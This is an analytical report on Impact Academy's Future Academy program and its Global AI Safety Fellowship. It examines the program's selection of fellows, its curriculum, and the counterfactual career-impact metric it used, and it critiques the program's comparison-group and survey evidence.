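# Impact Academy's Future Academy and Global AI Safety Fellowship: what the programs did and what their reported results show

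## What is Impact Academy, and what did Future Academy offer?

Impact Academy is a non-profit organization that prepares people for careers in reducing large-scale risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and the dangers of advanced AI. Vilhelm Skoglund, Sebastian Schmidt and Lowe Lundin founded it in February 2023, while their first program, Future Academy, was still under way. Future Academy ran from October 2022 to April 2023, admitted 25 students and people early in their careers, and treated AI as one subject among several. Impact Academy specialized in AI safety later, and in late 2024 it published *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship*, a call for people to take up funded placements with AI safety organizations. According to Lundin, the organization is now called SteadRise.

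The founders came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. People in the movement often compare causes, and ways of working on the same cause, because some seem to do far more good than others. Many are also longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. On that view, a catastrophe that ended civilization would be far worse than its immediate death toll, because the generations that would have followed would also be lost.

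Field-building means bringing people into a field, training them and connecting them, rather than doing the field's research. In AI safety, field-builders run courses and help people find a first job. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, once called for field-building projects that would introduce gifted young people to effective altruism, longtermism and catastrophic risk, and bring them together with people already working on such problems. Future Academy closely fits that description.

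### Founders, mission and money

Skoglund said in a profile for the program that he was secretary-general of Effective Altruism Sweden and coordinated the movement in the Nordic and Baltic countries. Schmidt, a medical doctor, had done biosecurity research at Stanford and co-founded Effective Altruism Denmark. He had also worked as a coach, which may explain why coaching was such a large part of the program. Lundin had studied engineering physics and worked on AI in venture capital and finance. The fullest account of the program is Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, which the organizers wrote themselves. Skoglund was chief executive, Schmidt directed the education and Lundin managed the project. They worked with an assistant and an intern, and all five were part-time, equal to about two full-time posts.

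In Impact Academy's *Brief Theory of Change and Plans*, the founders write that they started the organization "after running Future Academy", although the program still had one of its four retreats left at the founding date, February 2023. They describe the mission as enabling people around the world to become "leaders, thinkers, and doers who use their careers to mitigate global catastrophic risks". A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could gravely harm humanity as a whole.

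Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $62,000 for Future Academy, a little over a quarter of the program's cost. It said the grant was meant to introduce promising people to effective altruism and related ideas, and listed it under growing the community that works on catastrophic risk. The organizers said their aim was to equip students and early-career professionals with the thinking, skills and resources for ambitious careers that do a lot of good. The two aims are compatible, but a fellow (the organizers' word for a participant) could achieve the second without getting involved in effective altruism.

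Impact Academy says it then received over $3 million for setting up the organization and running its next projects in 2023, around thirteen times the cost of Future Academy. It did not break the sum down by donor. The organizers already had significant funding when they wrote their evaluation, so the donors who provided it were backing the team and the idea, and can have known very little about where the fellows' careers would lead.

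### Who got in

Future Academy tested its organizers' hypothesis that they could attract talented people who knew little or nothing of effective altruism and longtermism, came from regions the movement had hardly reached, and would make up a more diverse group than its existing members. The organizers reasoned that the program could make more difference to newcomers. Someone who already goes to the movement's conferences will probably hear about its internships and jobs anyway, and six more months of teaching may change little. The risk is that newcomers may also consider the ideas and reject them.

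About 400 people applied to Future Academy in 2022 through a two-step written application between June and September, and the organizers accepted 25. They rejected dozens of applicants, including many they thought promising, because those applicants were already highly engaged in effective altruism. Several people handled recruitment without much of a system, and the organizers later wished they had spent more time on marketing and reading applications. They spent $2,000 on advertising, which brought in at least three participants, at less than $700 each.

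The cohort's average age was 24, ranging from 18 to 32. Women made up 56% and students 72%. About 40% came from Southern and Eastern Europe, and 88% had little previous engagement with the movement, which the organizers defined as under 100 hours and no attendance at meet-ups. The organizers compared the cohort with a 2020 survey of the effective altruism community by the research organization Rethink Priorities, in which the average age was 29, 27% of respondents were women and 32% were students. The program's focus on students and beginners would explain the differences in age and student numbers, but it less easily explains the higher share of women.

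The four percentages almost certainly describe the 25 people admitted rather than the 21 who finished, because each gives a whole number of people out of 25 (14 women, 18 students, 10 from Southern and Eastern Europe, and 22 with little engagement) and none does out of 21. The organizers thought the four who dropped out did so mainly because they were busy with other things or did not suit the program. Depending on who left, women could have made up anywhere from 48% to 67% of those who finished.

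Impact Academy counted the hypothesis as confirmed in its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The confirmation is fairly modest, because a program that rejects engaged applicants will end up with unengaged fellows, and the 88% mostly reflects that rule. The organizers did learn that a new program with no reputation could find 25 newcomers it wanted among 400 applicants. This does not show whether those newcomers were as promising as the applicants who were rejected. The organizers judged promise from written applications, and afterwards they recommended using work tests or meeting candidates in person, because selection had proved hard. The regional figure counts where fellows came from, and some had already moved. One fellow whom the organizers profile came from East Africa but lived in Northern Europe, within reach of established groups.

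They also softened the rule in hindsight. For a future flagship program, they proposed giving about 20% of places to people moderately engaged in the movement, who could guide the rest, about 30% to people already close to its way of thinking, and the remaining half to candidates who are "more like a bet".

### Six months, four retreats

The program was free. It centered on four weekend retreats, called Impact Summits, with lectures, workshops and one-to-one conversations among fellows and teachers. Each retreat came with 15 to 20 hours of essential readings, podcasts and videos, for a total of 60 to 80 hours over the program. There were also online events every month, and every fellow had six sessions with a professional coach on personal and career questions. A fellow who did all the reading and attended every retreat would have passed the 100-hour mark by the end and no longer counted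 as a newcomer under the organizers' definition.

Future Academy had four modules, roughly one per retreat. The first introduced effective altruism and scientific and critical thinking, and its teachers included Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate in physics at Berkeley. The second covered the moral importance of the future and how to choose between global problems, then the threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate catastrophe. Its teachers included Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who directed the Global Priorities Institute, and Olle Häggström, a Chalmers mathematician who studies existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. The fellows also attended a Nobel Foundation event on the future of life.

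The third module was more practical. Fellows practised forecasting, heard how people had built careers in entrepreneurship and operations, and took a workshop on how to use the roughly 80,000 hours of a working life. They also studied AI governance, great power conflict, and global priorities research, which examines which problems most deserve attention. The teachers included Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher on emerging technology. The last module included criticism of what the fellows had learned. They presented their projects to a jury, took a second career workshop, and then went together to EAGx Nordics, an effective altruism conference for about 500 people, where they could meet others in the movement.

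AI was one of four threats in the second module and one of three causes in the third. The organizers list twelve teachers and describe only one, Fazl Barez, as working on AI safety. He was then a doctoral researcher in Edinburgh and a visiting student at Oxford. The module outline lists no technical AI training. Future Academy's results are therefore evidence about a broad introduction to effective altruism and longtermism, and only weak evidence about whether Impact Academy can train or place AI safety researchers.

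### The projects

Fellows started their own projects after the third retreat, on January 29, and had just under twelve weeks, until the fourth retreat on April 20. The organizers had told them early on that a project was coming but asked them not to dwell on it, so that they would stay open to new ideas. The two firm rules were that the work had to relate to something in the program and that each fellow had to hand something in. The organizers explicitly gave low priority to doing good directly through the project. They wanted fellows to learn by using the ideas, gain practical skills and contacts, and start on whatever they meant to do next. Each fellow had a mentor active in a relevant field. The organizers encouraged a meeting every two weeks, and 85% of fellows met their mentor at least four times.

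The fellows' projects varied widely. One fellow measured the sentiment of Twitter posts about the risks of AI, and another wrote a philosophical paper on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Other projects included an initiative to improve science, a plan for an organization to develop research talent in Tanzania, and applications for doctoral study in ethics and longtermism, which led to offers. A 23-year-old with a background in business administration had arrived hoping to manage ecosystem restoration. This fellow combined the project with a master's thesis and reviewed the research on how food supply chains hold up in a pandemic. The organizers had promised $10,000 to the best project and possible smaller grants to runners-up, and they gave out $20,000 in all. They selected five projects for short talks at EAGx Nordics, though according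 to the summary, four fellows presented there.

Of the 21 fellows who stayed, 18 submitted a project and three did not. The summary gives this as "3/18 didn't hand in a project", which contradicts the results chapter of the full evaluation, where 18 is the number of submissions. The completion rate was 86% among those who stayed, or 72% among those admitted. The organizers thought this was high compared with programs such as SERI, a research fellowship on existential risk.

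The organizers were less happy with what the fellows got out of their projects. Some pairings of fellow and mentor didn't work out, and only four fellows worked in pairs. But when the organizers ranked the parts of the program, based on their own and the fellows' opinions, they put projects in the top tier, along with contact with teachers, good lectures and workshops, and time with other fellows. Mentoring and coaching were in the second tier. The readings were in the third, although they took 60 to 80 hours.

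So the organizers found fault with the execution. For later programs they recommended spending a larger share of the time on projects and mentoring, encouraging more work in pairs, and considering separate tracks for research and entrepreneurship. They also wanted fewer ordinary lectures and better exercises, because they had used some in the workshops without testing them first. (The forum summary has "more normal lectures," evidently a slip, since the organizers recommend more active learning in the rest of the sentence.) Impact Academy adopted the idea of tracks in its plans for a second edition in India, with one for each type of career fellows might want to pursue.

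## How did Impact Academy score its effect on careers?

The organizers wanted Future Academy to lead to careers that do a lot of good, but most fellows had barely started their careers when the program ended in April 2023. So the organizers forecast how much good each fellow's career would do, once at the start of the program and once at the end, and multiplied the increase by the share they credited to the program. They called the result the counterfactual expected career contribution (CECC), where "counterfactual" refers to what would have happened without the program. The whole cohort's CECC was 22.8 points.

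### Two older measures

One existing measure was a count of "highly engaged" people. In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wrote that it wanted many more of these people, who care impartially about others, think very carefully about how to help, and take significant action, most likely through their careers. CEA set a high standard for each criterion and wanted strong evidence, such as an interview or a job at a demanding organization with close ties to the effective altruism movement.

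In *Description of primary metric*, Schmidt gives two reasons for rejecting this count. It scores everyone 0 or 1, although he believes a few people do most of the good, and he thinks it puts too much weight on engagement with the movement. The first objection is reasonable if he is right about how concentrated impact is, but a generous judgment about one person can add no more than 1 to a yes-or-no count, while it can add more on his scale. The second is only half fair, since CEA's definition is about motives, reasoning and action. CEA itself reported its growth in 2025 by tiers of engagement.

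Schmidt was happier with a score from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Its *Update on number of significant plan changes* explains how the score worked. 80,000 Hours recorded a plan change when someone reported that it had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would do more good. It gave each change 0.1, 1 or 10 points, depending on how much extra good it expected. People whose changes scored 10 had typically gone to work for an organization like the charity evaluator GiveWell, or had begun giving over $100,000 a year to effective organizations. Those who scored 1 had typically pledged to donate part of their income, and those who scored 0.1 had typically moved to a job that built useful skills but had no obvious link to a pressing problem. 80,000 Hours decided in 2017 to add scores of 100 and 1,000.

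80,000 Hours used a single number for the extra good a career change would do. Impact Academy kept the steep scale, but it rates the person's prospects before and after and decides separately how much credit to take. This makes the result easier to check, because a skeptical reader can change the credit without changing the ratings.

By then 80,000 Hours had replaced its own score. According to the 2019 entry of its *Our mistakes*, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), went back to some of the people behind its most valuable plan changes and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed, and Cotra estimated that it had overstated its impact by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours also found that its raters had been inconsistent because their standards weren't clear enough.

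Both problems matter for Impact Academy, which relies on the same two kinds of judgment. But the overstatement was worst for people who already had ties to effective altruism, since the movement often helps its members change careers anyway. Future Academy mostly turned such people away, so its organizers may have been less prone to that error. Choosing newcomers doesn't make the ratings more consistent, and probably makes rating harder, because newcomers have less of a track record.

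### From a person to a number

Impact Academy rated people's prospects on a scale called the expected career contribution (ECC). The table lists the scale's eight steps and the number of people Impact Academy placed on each. A priority path is a career that Impact Academy judges especially valuable, such as work on AI safety or pandemic prevention.

| ECC | Meaning | People before | People after |
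|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | On course to do harm | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Applied by chance, or has no especially promising career in view | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | Lasting interest in such programs, but no concrete plans or contributions | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Could do junior work on a priority path within about a year, but may lack the interest or ability to excel | 2 | 11 |
| 10 | Contributes at junior level, or has more than a 10% chance of becoming a 100, or both | 1 | 5 |
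| 20 | Holds a junior position and is on track to become a 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Contributes like someone with ten or more years of relevant work, or has about a 10% chance of becoming a 1,000, or both | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Among the best in the world, and a pioneer of an important cause | 0 | 0 |
| Total ECC | | 28 | 79 |

The steps on the scale are consistent with expected values, since a 10% chance of becoming a 100 is worth 10 points and a 10% chance of becoming a 1,000 is worth 100. Much of the value of a 10 therefore comes from the chance of a senior career that probably won't happen. Four more people were rated 10 after the program than before. If each had an independent 10% chance of becoming a 100, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of them did, so even perfectly accurate ratings could look like a failure twenty years later.

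The guide gives the lowest step no number, so it offers no way to subtract a harmful career from the total in proportion to the harm. Schmidt included the step because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022 while Future Academy was running. The warning signs Schmidt lists include a very high ego, manipulation and too much concern for appearances.

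The organizers first gave each fellow a provisional step on the scale, based on what Schmidt calls objective and observable outputs: jobs and internships, choice of studies, theses, forum posts, the fellow's project and, with less weight, donations. They then rated the fellow from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities (truth-seeking and reasoning, morality, personal development and well-being, and ability to excel) and from 0 to 3 on red flags, drawing on their own contact with the fellow, remarks from mentors and intuition. Finally, they moved the fellow up or down the scale by overall judgment, with no fixed rule for turning the ratings into a step.

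Impact Academy also counted stated career plans as observable outputs, which is generous. Fellows had spent six months learning which careers the organizers thought most valuable, and had taken two career workshops. A change of plans was the easiest result for the program to produce and for a fellow to drop later. Schmidt warns against "Goodharting" the metric, which means chasing a score until it no longer measures what it was meant to. Impact Academy made its final ratings after six months, although he also notes that 80,000 Hours found plan changes took a median of two years to show up in its records, with only one ever recorded within a year.

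The last step was to decide how much of each rise to credit to the program, using the fellow's own estimate and the organizers'. Schmidt allows four values:

- 0 if the program had almost nothing to do with it (under 2%)
- 0.1 if it had some influence (about 10%)
- 0.5 if it had substantial influence (about 50%)
- 1 if it was wholly responsible (about 100%)

The formula is then:

CECC = (ECC after − ECC before) × credit

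Impact Academy illustrates the calculation with an imaginary fellow called Alice. She starts at 2 because she may have a valuable career, but probably not on a priority path. By the end she scores 10 because she is applying for a full-time junior job on such a path. She and the organizers put the program's influence at 10%, so her CECC is (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8. Impact Academy's forum summary gives the correct answer of 0.8 but omits the brackets, and 10 − 2 × 0.1 is 9.8.

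The credit scale has no value between 0.1 and 0.5, and this gap can change a score substantially. Suppose a fellow rises from 1 to 10 and the program deserves 30% of the credit, or 2.7 points. The organizers have to award either 0.9 points or 4.5.

### Where the 22.8 points came from

Total ECC rose by 51 points, from 28 to 79, and the organizers credited the program with 22.8 of them, or about 45%. They report an average of 1.1 per fellow, which is 22.8 divided by the 21 fellows who finished. But the counts in the table add up to 25 people both before and after the program, so they seem to include the four who dropped out. Dividing by 25 instead gives an average of 0.9.

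The program cost $229,726, including staff salaries, or about $11,000 for each fellow who finished and about $10,000 per CECC point. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 similar programs, not including Impact Academy's, and found only one that published a full cost per outcome.

At $10,000 a point, moving one person from 0 to 10, which means at or near a first junior job, costs about $100,000 if the program deserves all the credit. Impact Academy usually claimed about half the credit for its 10s, so in practice $100,000 corresponds to roughly two such people. At half credit, it also corresponds to twenty people whom the program moved from 0 to 1, who now have a lasting interest but no concrete plans. The scale values these two outcomes equally, so a donor who would much rather have the two people near a job shouldn't rely on the cost per point alone.

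80,000 Hours estimated its own cost at £821 per point up to the end of 2015, far less than Impact Academy's. That figure is a poor benchmark because reading the 80,000 Hours website was the most common trigger for the changes it recorded in 2015, a pledge to donate was enough for a full point, and 80,000 Hours later admitted that it had overstated its role.

A few people account for most of Impact Academy's total. Impact Academy acknowledges this, and puts its influence at about 50% for "three-four" of the people who reached 10. The share can be roughly estimated from the published counts, though this is not Impact Academy's own calculation. With half the credit, a fellow who went from 2 to 10 adds 4 points and one who went from 1 to 10 adds 4.5. Four such fellows add 16 to 18 points, or 70% to 79% of the total. The true share is probably near the top of that range or slightly above it, because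 only two people started at 2 and anyone who started at 0 would add 5.

If the program deserved only 10% of the credit for those four, as in Alice's case, each would add 0.8 or 0.9 points. The cohort's total would fall to roughly 8 to 10 points, and the cost per point would rise to about $23,000 to $27,000. The fellows and their careers would be the same, so the change would come entirely from a different answer to a hypothetical question about four people. Halving everyone's credit instead, in line with Cotra's estimate for 80,000 Hours, would leave 11.4 points at about $20,000 each.

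Impact Academy's summary also mentions "11 fellows with a CECC score of 2". This must mean an ECC of 2, because the table lists 11 people at that step. Eleven CECC scores of 2 would add up to 22 of the 22.8 points, leaving 0.8 for everyone else, including the four people who reportedly earned most of the total.

### What earned a 10

The results depend heavily on the 10s, so it matters how strictly the organizers awarded them. For a 10, Schmidt requires significant action, such as excellent publications or a junior-level job, and a convincing case that the person wants to excel on a priority path and can. Impact Academy defines a 10 more loosely in its evaluation, where fellows' own projects also count as significant action. In its summary, a 10 is someone who is actively looking for a junior job or has had an internship.

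The evaluation includes a case study of a fellow, called A, who scored 10. He is the 23-year-old who had hoped to manage ecosystem restoration and ended up reviewing research on food supply chains. Before the program, he had read a book and some articles about effective altruism and joined a Slack channel. Afterwards, he hoped to work for a start-up dealing with an existential risk or, failing that, in operations or management at another high-impact organization. The organizers credited the program with about half of this change.

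A had changed direction and done relevant research, but he was still looking for the job. He meets the looser wording, but he meets Schmidt's only if a master's project counts as significant action, or if the organizers were right that he had more than a 10% chance of a senior career. The scale has no score between 2 and 10. If A started at 1 (Impact Academy doesn't give his first score), his score of 10 added 4.5 points to the cohort's total, and a 2 would have added 0.5. The choice between those scores would then account for 4 points, or about 18% of the total.

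The second case study, B, scored 2. B was also 23, came from East Africa and was finishing a double degree in international relations. He had never heard of effective altruism, but already wanted to improve the lives of three million people through entrepreneurship. During the program he joined an effective altruism residency, helped start a local group and ran a pilot project in East Africa. He planned to found an organization that would train local researchers, and to apply to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities.

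B's observable actions look at least as strong as A's. The organizers were confident that B would do something impressive but unsure how far the program's ideas would guide it, which fits their description of a 2 as someone who could go either way. The eight-point gap between the two men therefore seems to come mostly from how confident the organizers were about where each was heading. They had known both men for months, so their judgment may have been good. But two raters could easily disagree on such a judgment, and the evaluation reports no second, independent rating.

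### Several programs, one career

A reader named Riley raised a different problem in a comment on Impact Academy's forum summary. A career-advice organization may count someone's move into AI safety, a training program may count the same person's career, and the research organization that hires them may count their research. Each divides only its own costs by the whole benefit, so each looks more cost-effective than it is.

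Schmidt replied that CECC is explicitly meant to account for this, and went through the Alice example. He added that other organizations seemed careful too, and named 80,000 Hours, which he thought claimed only a modest number of career changes. The multiplier does help, because Impact Academy took credit for less than half of the rise it recorded, while a cruder evaluation would have credited it with the full rise.

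But it doesn't solve Riley's problem, because no program's multiplier depends on any other's. Suppose a person's ECC rises from 0 to 10, and the rise would not have happened without advice, training and a first job, each provided by a different organization. Each organization can truthfully set its credit at 1 and claim all 10 points, for a total of 30. If each claims half, the total is still 15. If each organization spent $40,000 and a funder valued the rise at $100,000, each would look like a bargain, but funding all three would cost $120,000.

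The claims can also add up to too little. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere, a forecaster who later taught in Future Academy's last module, prefers to divide credit by the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each participant adds on joining, across every order in which the participants could have joined. With three indispensable organizations, the last to join adds all 10 points. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets about 3.3 points and the total is 10. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

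The drawback of this method is that it requires many estimates. For three organizations, someone would have to estimate how the person's career would have gone under each of the eight possible combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with every further organization. Fellows already struggle to answer the question for one program. The simple counterfactual is still useful for some decisions. A donor deciding whether to fund Future Academy, with everything else in the movement staying as it is, wants to know what would change without the program, and an accurate multiplier would help answer that. Problems arise when donors add up the claims of several programs, or compare a program that claims credit freely with one that doesn't.

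The formula also leaves out the other applicants for a job. Thomas-Walters points out that placing someone in a job adds to a field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. Impact Academy's multiplier accounts for only the first condition. In one of Sempere's examples, a job produces 100 units of good, and any of three equally qualified people, who would otherwise be idle, could fill it. The Shapley value credits 75 units to the organization that created the job and about 8 to each candidate. On that reasoning, A, who was looking for a job at an existing organization, might add much less than his score of 10 suggests. B, who scored 2, wanted to start his own organization.

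## Do the comparison group and the surveys support the claimed effect?

Impact Academy credited Future Academy with about 45% of the rise in its fellows' scores, based on asking the fellows and the organizers what would have happened without the program. For comparison, when the organizers surveyed the fellows at the end of the program in April 2023, they also wrote to the 30 best applicants they had rejected, leaving out those already highly engaged in effective altruism, and offered a $20 gift card for answering. Impact Academy calls the 14 who answered its control group and describes the design as quasi-experimental because it had not assigned applicants to the program at random.

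Publishing even a limited comparison with rejected applicants is unusual. Three years later, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs in the audit had done so.

### Fourteen rejected applicants

The comparison is fair only if the 14 would have done about as well as the fellows had they been admitted. They had reached the final stage of the same application process, and the organizers acknowledged that they found selection hard. Thomas-Walters argues that rankings close to an admission cutoff are little better than chance, which makes narrowly rejected applicants a good comparison. But 30 is a lot of people to count as narrowly rejected from a program with 25 places. The organizers also preferred the people they admitted, and if they had any skill at spotting promise, the fellows would have done better even if the program had no effect.

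The 16 people who didn't answer could bias the result the other way. Someone who has lost interest in the subject is less likely to fill in a survey about it, so the 14 who answered may have been more interested than those who didn't.

A starting score would have helped with the first problem, but the comparison group has none. The organizers scored the fellows at the start from their application forms and two extra questionnaires. They also had the rejected applicants' forms and could have scored those the same way, though less fully. They kept the April survey short for the comparison group because they expected a longer one to discourage people from responding.

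Ten of the 14 had done nothing similar to Future Academy in the meantime. Of the other four, one had joined a similar fellowship, one had taken a local effective altruism career course, one had joined a program for people who run university groups, and one had got involved in their national effective altruism community and volunteered at a conference. The organizers thought it about 70% likely that the people in the career course and the university group program would have been better off at Future Academy, and 70% likely that the person in the similar fellowship was better off there. They were unsure about the volunteer.

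Impact Academy takes this as support for its belief that it can engage people who would not otherwise have got involved. That is reasonable for the ten of the fourteen rejected applicants who didn't find a substitute. But the organizers had picked these applicants as newcomers, and the other four had joined related activities on their own within about half a year of being rejected.

### Rebuilding the 40%

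The main result of the comparison is that the rejected applicants' final expected career contribution (ECC, the organizers' score for a person's career prospects) was 40% lower than the fellows'. The organizers scored the two groups in very different ways. They knew the fellows personally, had read their projects and had heard from their mentors. For the comparison group, they checked survey answers about career strategy for mentions of priority causes, such as biosecurity, and words like "x-risks" (existential risks). They looked up the four people whose answers seemed relevant on LinkedIn, then gave two of them a 10 and two a 2. They assumed that half of the other ten were 0s and half were 1s.

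This method favors the fellows, who had spent six months learning the vocabulary the organizers were searching for. A rejected applicant who described a good plan in other words could not have scored above 1. But the organizers may have been generous with the two 10s. They say they gave those scores because these people said they were taking up local community building while helping an AI safety researcher with operations. It is hard to judge from a short survey and a LinkedIn page whether someone meets Schmidt's standard for a 10.

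The arithmetic has problems as well. To make the groups comparable, the organizers multiplied the comparison group's results by 1.5, which turns 14 people into 21. But the fellows' table adds up to 25 people, so the 40% compares a total for 21 people with a total for 25. The comparison group's published table also disagrees with the text. The scores in the text are two 10s, two 2s and five 1s, which make 29 points, or 43.5 after scaling, but the table gives 46.5. The extra 3 points arise because the table has five people at 2 and 6.5 at 1, when scaling should give three at 2 and 7.5 at 1. The five can't be a scaling result, since no whole number of people multiplied by 1.5 makes five.

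The next table shows how the gap changes with each correction or assumption. All but the first row are recalculations from the published scores.

| Basis of the comparison | Comparison group | Fellows | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 46.5 | 79 | 41% |
| Published tables, per person | 2.21 | 3.16 | 30% |
| Scores in the text, per person | 2.07 | 3.16 | 34% |
| As above, if all ten low scorers were 1s | 2.43 | 3.16 | 23% |
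| As above, if all ten were 0s | 1.71 | 3.16 | 46% |
| Scores in the text, with one person moved from 1 to 10 | 2.71 | 3.16 | 14% |
| Scores in the text, with one person moved from 10 to 2 | 1.50 | 3.16 | 53% |

The best single figure for the gap is probably 34%, but the last two rows matter more because changing the organizers' opinion of one person, whom they knew from a survey and perhaps a LinkedIn page, can shrink the gap to 14% or widen it to 53%. The 16 people who didn't answer could matter even more. If half of them scored 0 and half scored 1, the average for all 30 would be 1.23 and the gap would be 61%.

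Excluding the program's four dropouts from the comparison would be unfair, because some of the rejected applicants would presumably have dropped out too, and nobody can remove them from the comparison group. Excluding the dropouts would also widen the 34% gap to 44% at most, if they were the four lowest scorers.

The 10s supply most of the points. Five of the 25 fellows (20%) scored 10, as did two of the 14 rejected applicants (14%). The samples are too small to show that these rates differ. If the program had no effect and the seven 10s were spread at random among the 39 people, fellows would get five or more of them about half the time.

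The fellows compare better when the threshold is lowered to a score of 2. Sixteen of the 25 fellows reached it, compared with four of the 14 rejected applicants, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable to the fellows only about 4% of the time. This is the strongest statistical evidence in the comparison, but it also depends most on the uneven scoring. The organizers gave fellows a 2 when they "could go either way", which is an easy judgment to make about someone they had known for six months, whereas a rejected applicant had to use the right words in a survey to get the same score.

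### If both groups had started level

Both groups' starting points matter because the program is supposed to change people. The People Lab at Harvard's Kennedy School accounted for starting points in a study of four American public service fellowships. It used online career profiles to follow fellows and similar finalists for up to 19 years. It then compared how each group's careers changed rather than only where they ended up, a method economists call difference-in-differences. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job.

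A crude comparison is possible for Future Academy if we assume that the rejected applicants started with the same average ECC as the fellows, 1.12. The fellows' average rose by 2.04 points, and under this assumption the rejected applicants' average rose by 0.95. The program would then be responsible for the remaining 1.09 points, or 53% of the fellows' rise, which is fairly close to the 45% that the organizers claimed using a completely different method.

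That mildly supports the organizers' estimates of credit, which were the weakest part of their calculation. But moving one comparison member from 1 to 10 would cut the program's share to 22%, and moving one from 10 to 2 would raise it to 81%. The share also depends on the assumption about starting points. If the rejected applicants had started half a point lower, as they might have if the organizers chose well, it would fall to about 29%.

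Random assignment would address differences in the groups' starting points, but not the problem of people dropping out. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports on applicants randomly assigned to a careers service or to no service. The differences between the two groups looked impressive, but people had dropped out of them at different rates, so the service may not have caused the differences.

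A closer parallel is Leaf, a British program that introduces talented teenagers to effective altruism and related ideas. Three months after its 2023 residential program, Leaf compared the teenagers it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting statistically for differences between them, according to its *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*. Leaf worked with Michael Noetel, who also advised Future Academy's organizers. It found some positive changes, but fewer than it had hoped for given the cost, and it stopped giving priority to residential programs. Leaf's participants were much younger than Future Academy's, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it does show that a careful comparison can disappoint people who believe in a program.

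Future Academy's organizers also compared it, more loosely, with three research fellowships on existential risk in Stanford, Cambridge and Switzerland. They guessed that Future Academy probably caused bigger career shifts, while the fellowships were better at training committed people in research. They thought so partly because the fellowships' participants did not report becoming more likely to pursue careers in existential risk. People who already plan on such a career can't report much of an increase, so the difference may only reflect who applied.

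### What people said about themselves

The most striking survey result is the fellows' average satisfaction score, 9.6 out of 10 against 6.7 for the comparison group of rejected applicants. Fellows were scoring how likely they were to recommend Future Academy to a friend or colleague similar to themselves. The organizers asked the rejected applicants the same question about whatever they had done instead, but ten of the 14 had done nothing similar, so it is unclear what most of them were rating. The organizers also point out that only the fellows had a reason to be polite.

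The fellows clearly liked the program. Its net promoter score, which is the percentage of people answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below, was 88.9, so at least 16 of the 18 respondents gave a 9 or 10. But high scores are common for free programs like this. Leaf averaged 9.0 across its online fellowships in early 2024, including one on AI whose curriculum had taken much less effort.

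The difference in contacts is more informative. Fellows began with an average of three people they could ask for good advice or a favor related to their plans to do good. They gained 14.2 more through Future Academy, while the comparison group gained 3.2 through what they did instead. Impact Academy describes this as growth by a factor of 4.5 against a factor of 2, but it calculated the two factors differently. The fellows' factor is roughly the number of contacts gained divided by the starting number. The comparison group's factor is the final number divided by the starting number, which the organizers had to assume. Calculated the second way, the fellows' factor is 5.7, so the organizers understated their program's result.

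The program very likely gave fellows new contacts, since each met about twenty other fellows as well as teachers, a mentor and a coach. This is probably the best-supported effect in the evaluation. Its importance depends on whether fellows later used those contacts, and nobody asked about that in April.

The result for career plans is less favorable. Among fellows, 92% said they had changed their career strategy in a way that would make their career slightly or much more impactful, compared with 71% of rejected applicants. In a group of 14, that gap is about three people. The 92% is also hard to reconstruct, because no whole number of people out of 18 to 21 rounds to it.

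Both groups judged their own careers, so this result avoids the uneven scoring behind the ECC comparison, although fellows may have felt some pressure to report progress. Most of the rejected applicants also thought their plans had improved, though they had largely done nothing similar to the program. People in their early twenties who apply to a program about doing good with their careers evidently rethink those careers even without it. The organizers acknowledge that the difference is smaller than the one in ECC and "somewhat weakens the indication" that the program had an effect. Their forum summary lists the two percentages among the successes but omits this caveat.

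### Well-being and coaching

The organizers gave fellows four sets of questions before and after the program, and report that two of the four well-being measures rose significantly. In the table, the effect size is the change in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this big if nothing had really changed.

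| Measure | Before | After | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of positive and negative feelings | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Psychological well-being | 37.4 | 41.9 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Life as a whole, on a ladder from 0 to 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Attitudes to a longtermist career | | | 0.96 | 0.004 |

The last measure has the largest effect, but it has little to do with well-being. It covers how well a career protecting the long-term future fits the fellow's values, how able the fellow feels to pursue one, and how connected the fellow feels to people who do. Of the three measures of well-being, only psychological well-being shows a significant result. A common correction for running four tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the result is not significant at that level.

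The survey results don't support the organizers' claim that the fellows "appeared to have gotten happier because of the program." The measure closest to happiness, the balance of feelings, hardly changed relative to its spread, and the fellows' rating of their lives didn't change. The comparison group didn't answer these questions, so even the rise in psychological well-being might have happened without the program.

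In their answers about longtermist careers, fellows reported feeling much more capable and connected, but only a minor increase in how well such a career fitted their values. The program seems to have made people who were already sympathetic more confident and connected, and to have converted few others. The randomized careers studies found no effect on attitudes, though their authors weren't very worried, since people can do more good without changing their attitudes.

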